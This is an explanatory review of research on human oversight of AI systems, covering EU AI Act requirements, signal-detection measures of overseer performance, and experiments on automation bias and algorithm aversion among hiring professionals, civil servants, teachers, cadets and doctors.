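# How human oversight of AI systems is studied, and whether the findings carry over from one deployment to another

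## What human oversight is and how its success is measured

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system in use and intervening when its output or behaviour creates a risk. For example, a radiologist might correct a program's report on a head scan, or a caseworker might set aside a computed risk score. Lawmakers and companies rely on such people to catch problems that engineers could not remove. Psychologists studied similar work in aviation and nuclear power for decades before AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from that research.

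*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice a mistake doesn't count. An organisation has to assign oversight staff, train them and give them a place in its structure. Participants who play the same role in an experiment are not oversight staff and may behave differently.

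*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for an overseer to be effective: the power to change what the system does or what follows from it, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and the intention to reduce the risk. A stop button that doesn't work fails the first condition, and a shift too dull for a normal person to stay attentive fails the third. An inspector can check a button or a rota fairly easily, but finding out whether somebody knows enough to recognise a wrong output takes a test. How far a checklist can replace such a test is disputed, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) explains.

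Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), likewise looks for a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. The least demanding goal of oversight is a handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the person has to spot a bad output and decide whether to override it. The most ambitious goal is synergy, where the person and system together outperform either one alone.

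### Approving, monitoring and reviewing later

Some overseers approve each output before it takes effect. Others monitor a running system and correct it, so any output they don't check goes through. An approver leaves a decision on every output for researchers to measure, but when a monitor doesn't intervene, they may have agreed with the output or may not have seen it. The point at which overseers step in also determines what they can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an AI agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the commands that carry it out.

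Oversight also differs by when it happens. In the hospital example that Gaube and colleagues use, a program flags possible bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who overrides the flag for one patient is doing live review and can prevent the harm. A clinical safety officer who checks weeks of pooled results for a gradual loss of accuracy is too late to help that patient, but can see patterns that no single scan shows and have the program retrained or restricted. Unequal treatment of groups also often shows up only in pooled results. A compliance officer may also enforce the rules and contracts that govern the system. One person can hold more than one of these roles, and may be good at one but not another.

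### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, a regulation published in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their capacities and limits, monitor them for anomalies and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. For some remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system (the deployer) acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border work. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,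 training, authority and support.

These rules do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems "effectively", but it does not specify what share of errors they must catch.

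The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and note that automation bias is the only one the Act mentions. People also reject good output, so a measure of oversight has to cover both errors.

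### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe the overseer's task using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to explain how people tell a signal from noise. Each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer, who overrides the output if that suspicion passes a threshold called the criterion. Wrong outputs tend to arouse more suspicion than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap.

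Two proportions describe the result. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects. Sensitivity combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the overseer's suspicion follows bell curves of the same width for wrong and correct outputs, d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. An overseer who cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones has a d′ of zero.

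Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The share of wrong outputs, here 5%, is the error prevalence. Overseer A overrides 40 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 correct ones, for a hit rate of 0.80, a false-alarm rate of 0.10 and a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Overseer B overrides 135 outputs at random and can expect to catch about 7 errors. B's hit and false-alarm rates are both near 0.135, so d′ is about zero. Both overseers have an override rate of 13.5%, so that figure alone can't show which one is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

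This matters for how organisations audit their reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, arguing that an operator who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing. This check is sound but limited, since B would pass it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends qualitative review of individual cases alongside the numbers.

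Sensitivity alone isn't a sufficient measure either, because people with equal sensitivity can set very different thresholds. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which the overseers are language models, illustrates its measures with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. Overseer C in the table has these rates, which give a d′ of about 2.1, the same as A's. D has the same sensitivity but overrides very rarely.

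| Overseer | Wrong outputs overridden (of 50) | Correct outputs overridden (of 950) | Override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 95 | 13.5% | 2.1 |
| B, at random | about 7 | about 128 | 13.5% | 0 |
| C, suspicious | about 50 | 551 | 60% | 2.1 |
| D, sparing | 19 | 7 | 2.6% | 2.1 |

Which of them does best depends on what the mistakes cost. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard rule in a framework for testing how well people work with AI. An overseer should override only when the evidence is β* times likelier to come from a wrong output than from a correct one, where

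β* = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (stakes on a correct output ÷ stakes on a wrong one)

The stakes on a correct output are the value of leaving it alone plus the loss from a false alarm, and the stakes on a wrong output are the value of a hit plus the loss from a miss. With 950 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones, the first ratio, of correct outputs to wrong ones, is 19. If the stakes are equal, β* is also 19, and D does about as well as anyone with this sensitivity can, despite missing 31 of the 50 errors. A misses only 10 but adds 95 false alarms, for a total of 105 mistakes, compared with 50 if there were no overseer. A's threshold makes sense where the stakes are about twelve times as high on a wrong output as on a correct one. This might be so if a false alarm takes two minutes to recheck and a miss means a patient goes without treatment.

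So a hit rate on its own says rather little, and a test that scores only hits, as Peh and colleagues remark, rewards suspicion.

The same terms distinguish two ways automation bias can lower the hit rate. Laux and Ruschemeier report that psychologists see the bias mainly as a matter of attention. A person who barely looks can hardly tell wrong outputs from correct ones, so d′ falls. Peh and colleagues describe over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, which fits a person who has doubts but lets the output pass. In that case d′ can stay the same. More time per case might help the first person but do little for the second, who may need permission to disagree. Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that measures against automation bias could make overseers systematically discount good output, which would move them towards C in the table.

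Studies define hits and false alarms differently, so readers have to check the definitions. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. With these labels, A would have a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, and d′ would not change. But *Beyond AI advice* counts only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, so its rates measure something different from A's.

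### Ground truth and seeded errors

These rates all require a ground truth, an independent standard for whether each output is right or wrong. For a brain bleed, later scans may supply one. Laux and Ruschemeier show that ground truth can be hard to establish in other settings, using a hiring example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker. A provider declares its system fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, a ratio of 75%. This fails the provider's standard, but the employer may reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such statistics. Ground truth is even harder to establish in court, because only another legal procedure can test whether a legal decision is correct.

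Researchers can avoid part of the problem by planting errors themselves, so they know what the overseer should catch. When Peh and colleagues instructed a language model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed that they had asked for an error. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied, choosing types that are common in machine-written summaries, such as claims the source does not contain. They also place true but surprising statements beside the errors to measure false alarms.

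Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and there are usually few of them. Somebody who catches five errors out of five has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit to the count and one to the number of errors, which turns five out of five into 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92. This makes z finite, but five errors still provide less information than fifty.

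### What people say, what they do, and what they correct

A study of oversight can record what overseers say, such as how confident they are or how carefully they believe they checked. It can record what they do, such as how long they look, what they open and how often they override the AI. It can also check whether the errors were actually corrected. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured all three in one coding experiment, but many studies measure only one or two.

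These measures are poor substitutes for one another. Self-report captures what people believe about their skill, which Peh and colleagues treat as separate from the skill itself. Most instruments in the field still rely on self-report. A 2024 review that they cite found 16 scales of AI literacy, of which only 3 tested performance. Behaviour is a closer measure, but it doesn't distinguish B from A, because both are equally busy. Even a correct rejection can mislead, because the overseer may have rejected the wrong output for a bad reason. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore separately counts the cases where the overseer names the actual fault. A person who rejects a wrong dose may also replace it with another wrong dose.

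### Validity and transfer

Researchers ask four questions to judge whether a study of human oversight supports its conclusion. One is whether the study has isolated the cause it claims, which is called internal validity. For example, if one group of staff sees wrong outputs and another sees correct ones, the groups should not also differ in experience or workload.

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. The override rate is not a valid measure of skill, as A and B illustrate. A test of how well people check work can also be invalid if they may ask an AI for help, because it may measure the AI's skill instead of theirs. When Peh and colleagues gave their model the source and a draft containing errors, it corrected every error in all 15 runs.

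Ecological validity is how closely a study's task, stakes and setting match the real work. A study that gives participants a mock case file has less of it than one that observes caseworkers on the job, who have a queue of cases and a supervisor who dislikes delay.

External validity, or transfer, is whether a finding from one setting holds in another. Here, a setting is a deployment, meaning one AI system in use in one organisation, with its own task, staff, rules and workload. Suppose A moves to a deployment where only 1% of outputs are wrong. If both of A's rates stayed the same, A would catch 8 errors in 1,000 outputs and raise 99 false alarms, so about one override in thirteen would be justified, down from three in ten. But the rates might change. A may check less carefully when errors are rare, and a different model may make kinds of errors that A has never learned to spot.

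An effect modifier is a feature of the setting that changes the size or direction of a finding. Modifiers may include how often errors occur, the overseers' training, time pressure, their authority to say no, and the model itself. To rely on a result from a court, a hospital would need to know which of these modify the effect and whether anyone has measured them in both places.

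## A paid experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates. They ran the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, because EU law relies on human overseers to prevent this kind of harm. Hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants. Some worked alone, some got advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and the rest from a model that didn't.

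The method comes from behavioural economics. Researchers recruit people online and pay them according to how their decisions turn out, which gives them a reason to try. Economists who run such experiments also have a rule against lying to participants, so they can't present invented applicants as real. If they said the applicants were invented, participants might not care whom they chose. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore needed real applicants who did something measurable and stood to gain if a professional picked them.

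### The applicants and the models

In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries played the applicants. For the hiring half, they had five minutes to solve as many sums of four small numbers as they could. They got 61 right on average, with a range of 18 to 120. For the lending half, they played a trust game. An applicant who receives a loan of 100 points invests it, ends up with 300 and may repay any amount, including nothing. On average, they chose to repay 108. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant had performed, which is rare in research on hiring.

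The researchers used these results to train four random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees. Two predicted which applicants would be in the top 30% at sums, and two did the same for repayment. In each pair, the "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and the "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried keeping all six inputs and reweighting the training data to protect both traits at once, but the results weren't satisfactory. The interview score summarised applicants' answers to questions such as whether they had tried their best at the sums, and didn't come from an actual interview.

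The generic models were right about 91% of the time and the fair ones 84.5% of the time. A model that predicted "no" for every applicant would be right 70% of the time. The researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants, so the models might do worse on new people. That matters less here than it would for a product, since the professionals chose among the same applicants.

### What the professionals saw and earned

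The polling company Ipsos recruited the professionals from commercial panels in the summer of 2023. Of the 2,852 who entered the survey, 985 failed questions checking whether they understood the experiment. Others gave up, and the researchers removed people who finished suspiciously fast or slowly. This left 1,411 participants, split almost evenly between hiring and banking. Of these, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair model and 477 had the generic one.

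Participants first stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they favoured. Each then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Participants with a model also saw its grades, on a five-step scale from −− to ++, for each characteristic and for the applicant overall. The generic models gave gender high importance and graded men above women. They also graded Germans above Italians, but by a smaller margin.

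The researchers did not hide any of this. Participants with the generic model read that its grades included the effect of gender and nationality, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants with the fair model read that relying on it would ensure they did not. A comprehension question asked whether the model discriminated, and another whether they had to follow it. (They didn't.)

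In the hiring half, participants received four points for each sum their chosen applicant had solved, minus a wage of 100 points. Each 100 points was worth €4.30, so hiring somebody who solved 60 sums earned about €6. Bankers received whatever their borrower repaid. Average earnings on top of the participation fee were €6.00 in hiring and €4.40 in banking, according to the conference paper on the same study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The decisions also affected applicants' pay. Of the 528 applicants, 316 got a job or a loan, and the other 212 received only their participation fee.

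### How far they followed the advice

Accounts of this result conflict. *Fair decision-making* (2024), a summary of the study by the Commission's EU Policy Lab, reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that overseers followed the advice in 55% of cases.

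According to the full report, the 55% applies only to the strongest recommendations, where the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, the widest gap the researchers allowed. Choosing between two applicants by coin toss would match the model's recommendation 50% of the time, so "largely ignored" is the better description, and the abstract's wording is misleading.

Even the 55% figure may include choices the grades didn't influence, because a person who never looks at them may like the same applicants as the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore compared choices while holding the applicants' characteristics constant, and found that a better grade still slightly raised an applicant's chances of being chosen.

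The fair model had no more influence than the generic one, although the researchers had predicted that people would follow it more often. Participants with the generic model rated it as fair as the others rated the fair model, even though they had read that it could lead them to discriminate. People who reported relying on the model didn't follow it more than others did, which is another reason to distrust self-reports in this field.

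Ignoring the models cost the participants money, as the following averages from the report show.

| Group | Participants | Sums by the chosen applicant | Sums by the recommended applicant | Points repaid by the chosen applicant | Points repaid by the recommended applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 460 | 59.1 | – | 109.1 | – |
| Fair model | 474 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic model | 477 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

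Professionals who worked alone picked applicants no better than chance, and those who got advice from a model did no better. They resemble overseer B from the previous section. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this, rather than automation bias, was the main problem in their experiment.

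But the sums were small. Someone who always followed the model could have expected to earn between 22 and 84 cents more, depending on the model and the task. Participants also never learned how their chosen applicants had performed, so they had no way to discover that the model was better at choosing applicants than they were.

### What happened to gender and nationality bias

Among professionals who worked alone, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. This slight bias against men is surprising, given that 51% of the professionals had stated a preference for male applicants. Bankers showed no measurable gender bias of their own. People favoured their compatriots, and an applicant from the other country was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen.

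With the fair model, the gender gap disappeared, a shift of around four points. Nationality bias did not change. German professionals still chose against Italians, even though the model's grades did not factor in nationality. It isn't clear why leaving a trait out of the grades would remove one bias but not the other. Chance may be part of the reason, since the original gender gap was small and statistically significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

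The generic model made professionals less likely to choose Italians. Its effect on gender is less clear because the researchers describe it in two ways. According to the conference paper, the bias against men became a bias against women. According to the detailed results in the 2025 report, the bias against men shrank overall and, among male professionals, became a bias against women. The second description seems safer because the researchers also found in that report that the model's grades for gender only marginally influenced choices.

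The researchers conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic model, and some of the model's bias did reach the final decisions. But if the model had decided alone, men would probably have done far better than they did, because gender was one of the factors it weighted most heavily. The professionals blocked much of this bias by giving the model little weight, which also meant discarding its useful information. Oversight therefore looks like a failure when compared with using no AI, but it may look like a partial success when compared with full automation.

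Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a less obvious worry, taken from work by the economist T. A. Khan, that an unbiased model might help a biased person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a manager hires a man unless the woman's work is better by at least two points, and the woman would score 7 and the man 6. With exact predictions, the manager hires the man. Without them, the manager might guess 8 and 5 and hire the woman by mistake. Better information removes the errors that used to help the disfavoured group.

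The experiment showed no sign of this. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had a fair model, a generic model or no model. This is only mildly reassuring, because they hardly used the models, which therefore had little chance to sharpen their judgement. The worry could still prove right in a workplace where staff rely on accurate scores.

### What the interviews and the workshop added

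The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each. The interviewees replayed one of the choices while thinking aloud and then saw how the model had arrived at its grades. Seven of them, all Italian, also joined online group discussions.

Many put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy, and one German interviewee said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI systems. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a later summary of the study, lists this loyalty to the company among the main findings.

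It does not explain the experimental results, however, because the experiment involved no employer and no company policy on whom to prefer. The interviews point to a pressure that could make oversight worse at work than it was in the online experiment, but 13 volunteers are too few to show how common that pressure is.

Interviewees were happy to let AI process data, less happy to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge people's softer qualities. Several wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also believed that they could see how an applicant's characteristics fit together, and wrongly thought that the model just added them up. The model was a random forest, which does take account of combinations. Gaudeul and colleagues suspect that the explanations they showed to help overseers encouraged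 this mistake, because people took them for the model itself. The explanations came from LIME, software that approximates a complicated model with a simple list of pluses and minuses.

The expert workshop brought 14 specialists in AI, ethics, design and related fields to Brussels for a day. It produced ideas rather than evidence, partly with the help of home-made tarot cards. Most usefully, the experts questioned the label "fair", because removing gender and nationality from a model doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Other characteristics can carry some of the same information. Income, for instance, often differs between men and women. The experts also wanted organisations to monitor the decisions that people and AI make together, instead of testing only the AI. The experiment supports this, because nationality bias persisted with a model labelled fair.

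### How close the experiment came to real work

Researchers use artificial tasks partly because "getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible", as Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington, senior author of a similar hiring experiment, told HCAMag in *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Even employers who shared their records would rarely know how the rejected applicants would have performed. The Joint Research Centre's design avoids both problems. It assigned the models at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from the people in them. The researchers also registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data and code.

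The participants were real professionals, of whom 44% had spent more than five years in their field and 55% often used decision-support software. They may not be typical, however. The researchers had no official statistics on the two professions to compare the sample with. They also excluded about a third of entrants for misunderstanding the instructions, although staff who misunderstand a system at work usually stay in their jobs.

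The applicants were real too, but the jobs and loans were not. Nobody had to work with the person they hired or explain a bad loan to a manager. Participants had no queue of cases to get through, and those who discriminated did not risk a complaint or their career. They also had less information and fewer options than usual. A recruiter would normally see a CV and talk to the applicant, and could turn down both candidates.

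In the interviews and group discussions, participants found the set-up relevant to their work but objected to several details. Recruiters saw little use for an applicant's income, and bankers little use for education. Both groups thought the interview deserved more weight. One recruiter asked for a résumé, and a banker wanted to know about housing and marital status. Others wanted a finer scale, such as 0 to 100, and reasons for the grades. These complaints bear on the main result, because someone who can judge job applicants isn't necessarily good at guessing who is quick at arithmetic. It's not surprising, then, that the professionals picked no better than chance. They might also trust a model more, or catch its mistakes more often, on a task they knew well.

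A more basic limitation is that nobody asked the participants to oversee anything. They were told to pick applicants who would perform well, and they were paid only for that. Following the generic model's advice paid more than following the fair model's, so anyone who rejected it for the sake of fairness could expect to earn less. The experiment therefore shows what people do about a biased model when they know of the bias but have neither instructions nor an incentive to correct it. Many workplaces may be like this. The experiment doesn't show how the same professionals would behave if their employer made fairness part of the job, told them when to override the model and checked whether they did.

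## The same experiment with citizens, civil servants and teachers

The hiring and banking professionals largely ignored a model's advice, but they might have ignored a colleague's just as readily. A label experiment can test whether the source matters. Researchers show everyone the same advice, but tell a randomly chosen group that it comes from an algorithm and the rest that it comes from a person. If one group follows the advice more than chance would explain, the difference comes from what participants believe about the source.

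This design measures extra deference to machines, which is narrower than automation bias. If people accept bad advice from both sources without checking it, the experiment shows no difference between the two groups, even though the oversight is poor.

### Three Dutch studies

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, ran three label experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If more people stuck with the prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm, that would suggest automation bias.

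Two of the studies used Dutch citizens, 605 in one and 904 in the other. The third used 1,345 civil servants. People did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in any of the three studies.

The study with 904 citizens also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence: people follow advice more when it fits a stereotype. It happened about equally with the algorithm and the expert. An organisation that tracks only its overall override rate could easily miss it, because a reviewer who challenges bad predictions about one group but accepts them about another could still have an ordinary rate.

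The civil servants did not show selective adherence. One possible reason is that civil servants are supposed to treat people equally and have practice in applying rules. Another, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc favour, is that the childcare benefits scandal had made them more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. The scandal had dominated Dutch politics shortly before the study. The tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm that took nationality into account, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

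The scandal also counts against the idea that the profession alone protects people, because the officials who relied on the algorithm were civil servants too. But the study can't confirm the effect of the scandal either, because all its participants had lived through it and there was no comparison group. Repeating the study with Dutch citizens after the scandal, or with civil servants in another country, would help separate the two explanations.

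The difference could also be due to chance. Only one citizen study tested for selective adherence. It found the effect, and the civil servant study did not. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't by themselves show that the groups differ. The civil servant sample was larger, so that study is less likely to have missed an effect of the same size, but the citizen result could itself be a fluke. The researchers proposed the scandal as an explanation after seeing the result, and although it is plausible, it doesn't establish that civil servants are immune to selective adherence.

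### Greek teachers and the harsh grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 working teachers in Greece one student exercise each, in a subject they taught. The exercise already had an incorrect grade of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and half read that an AI system had. Unlike the Dutch studies, this experiment also varied the direction of the error. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were right and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was right and the fair grade was 2.

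A list beside the exercise marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could work out the fair grade by counting. Each teacher entered a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. The experiment therefore tests whether teachers are willing to depart from a grade they can see is wrong, rather than whether they can spot a subtle error.

| Version | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
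|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they believed an AI had given it. The paper reports that the remaining error was 22% larger, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the 1.38 points of error that remained when the grade was attributed to a colleague. The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or 14%. The larger figure comes from adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, usual strictness and other characteristics. Both figures are compatible with the data, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

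The lenient version showed no clear difference between the labels. Its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, so the label may still have made a difference there. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, the effect of the AI label differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

Popular accounts describe some of these results imprecisely. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from one of the researchers' universities, reports that the AI label made correction less likely, but the 22% measures the size of the remaining error, not the number of teachers who made a correction. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, writes that teachers returned the lenient grade to its fair level. On average they were still about 1.8 points away from it, further than in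 the harsh version, and this remaining error was about the same under both labels.

The AI label also accounts for only a small part of the error. A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would be 3 points off the fair grade of 8. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the grade were still 1.38 points off on average, and the AI label added 0.2 or 0.3. It isn't clear how much of the 1.38 points comes from the suggested grade, because no group graded the work without one. Some teachers may have disagreed that four right answers out of five deserve an 8. The AI label still had an effect when the researchers moved the fair grade up or down by a point.

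### Why the teachers may have deferred

After grading, the teachers rated the colleague or AI system on ability, responsibility, fairness and other qualities. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers took the AI's strictness as a sign of competence. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each separately and the ratings overlap.

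This explanation has weaker support than the main result, and the researchers call the evidence for it suggestive. The paper reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, but elsewhere it reports that the AI label went with higher perceived ability when the grade was harsh. Dolan repeats both statements. The order of the questions is also a problem. Teachers rated ability after choosing a grade, so those who had left the harsh grade unchanged might have rated the AI's ability highly to justify that choice.

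The AI label had a clear effect on harsh grades among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. The effect was close to zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology. The confidence intervals overlap for some of these comparisons and the paper advises caution, so this evidence doesn't justify a school choosing its reviewers by age. Monash Business School nevertheless presents the differences as one of the study's most striking findings.

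The public part of the registration filed before the experiment (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*) describes 600 participants in two groups, one for each label. It does not mention splitting the grades into harsh and lenient, although the main finding depends on that split. The researchers may have planned the split in the part that is not public. If they added it later, it is more important to repeat the experiment.

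### Army cadets and family doctors

Two other recent experiments compared advice from AI with advice from another source, and neither produced the Greek study's result. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds per picture, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age in nine countries.

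Neither group responded significantly more to the AI than to the analyst. The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they knew, but the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right. A description of a system's testing can therefore sway overseers even when it doesn't reflect the system's accuracy.

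The cadets also changed their answers much less often overall. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain why the cadets seemed less prone to automation bias. But the cadets were also better at the task. In the practice round they got 77% of the aircraft right, against 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. AI tools also became much more familiar between the two surveys, which were run in 2022 and 2025.

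Doctors in Denmark gave AI less weight than a tool they already used. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked 372 family doctors to estimate the probability that patients described in short case notes had a urinary tract infection. The doctors then saw a positive or negative result from either a hypothetical AI tool or a dipstick, the standard quick urine test. The study described both as detecting 80% of infections and giving a correct negative result for 60% of uninfected patients.

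With these figures, a positive result should double the odds of infection (0.8 ÷ 0.4) and a negative one should cut them to a third (0.2 ÷ 0.6). A doctor who starts at 50% should therefore move to 67% after a positive result or 25% after a negative one, whichever tool produced it. The doctors shifted their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result but by 10.9 points after an AI result, which is 41% less. About a third of the doctors with the AI tool hardly changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick.

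The direction of the advice mattered here too. After a positive AI result the doctors adjusted by about the right amount, but after a negative one they adjusted too little. They also prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. The Greek teachers, similarly, accepted severe advice from the AI more than generous advice. But the Dutch participants also saw unfavourable predictions and did not defer more to the algorithm, so these results do not show that people generally find AI more believable when the news is bad.

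### What carries over between groups and tasks

Whether the participants are professionals doesn't predict the result. Civil servants treated the algorithm and the expert alike, teachers deferred more to the AI when it was harsh, and doctors gave it less weight than a dipstick test. In the Dutch research, which used similar designs, neither citizens nor civil servants deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert, but selective adherence did not appear in both groups. Findings from the same experiment with lay participants may therefore differ in whether they hold for professionals.

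Part of the disagreement may come from what each study compared the AI with. The effect of an AI label is the difference between how people respond to two sources, so it also depends on what they think of the other source. The Dutch study compared an algorithm with an expert, the Greek study compared an AI with a teacher's colleague, and the Danish study compared an AI with a test that doctors used routinely. A teacher may feel freer to correct a colleague than an outside expert, which would make the AI look more influential in Greece even if teachers and civil servants trusted AI equally. Nobody has tested this by giving the same people all three comparisons.

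The tasks differed as well. The Greek teachers could count the right answers, the Dutch participants had to weigh conflicting evidence, and the Danish doctors had exact accuracy figures but no way to know whether a particular patient was infected. An employer who wants to know how its own staff would behave therefore can't rely only on the study with the most similar job title. To isolate the effect of profession, researchers would need to give lay people and professionals the same task at the same time. The Dutch and West Point comparisons both come close, but in each, public awareness of AI may have changed considerably between the surveys.

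### One encounter with a label

The Greek teachers spent a median of seven minutes on the whole survey and graded one exercise with a suggested grade. They never found out whether the AI was usually right. In a school that used such a system all year, teachers might learn that it grades too harshly and start to correct it, or they might stop checking after a hundred good grades. A label can't reproduce that kind of experience. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with systems that were constantly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied.

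The advice is identical under both labels, so the design also removes the differences between a real system and a colleague, such as the kinds of mistakes they make and the explanations they give. Every suggested grade in the Greek experiment was wrong, so the study can't measure how often participants reject correct suggestions (the false-alarm rate).

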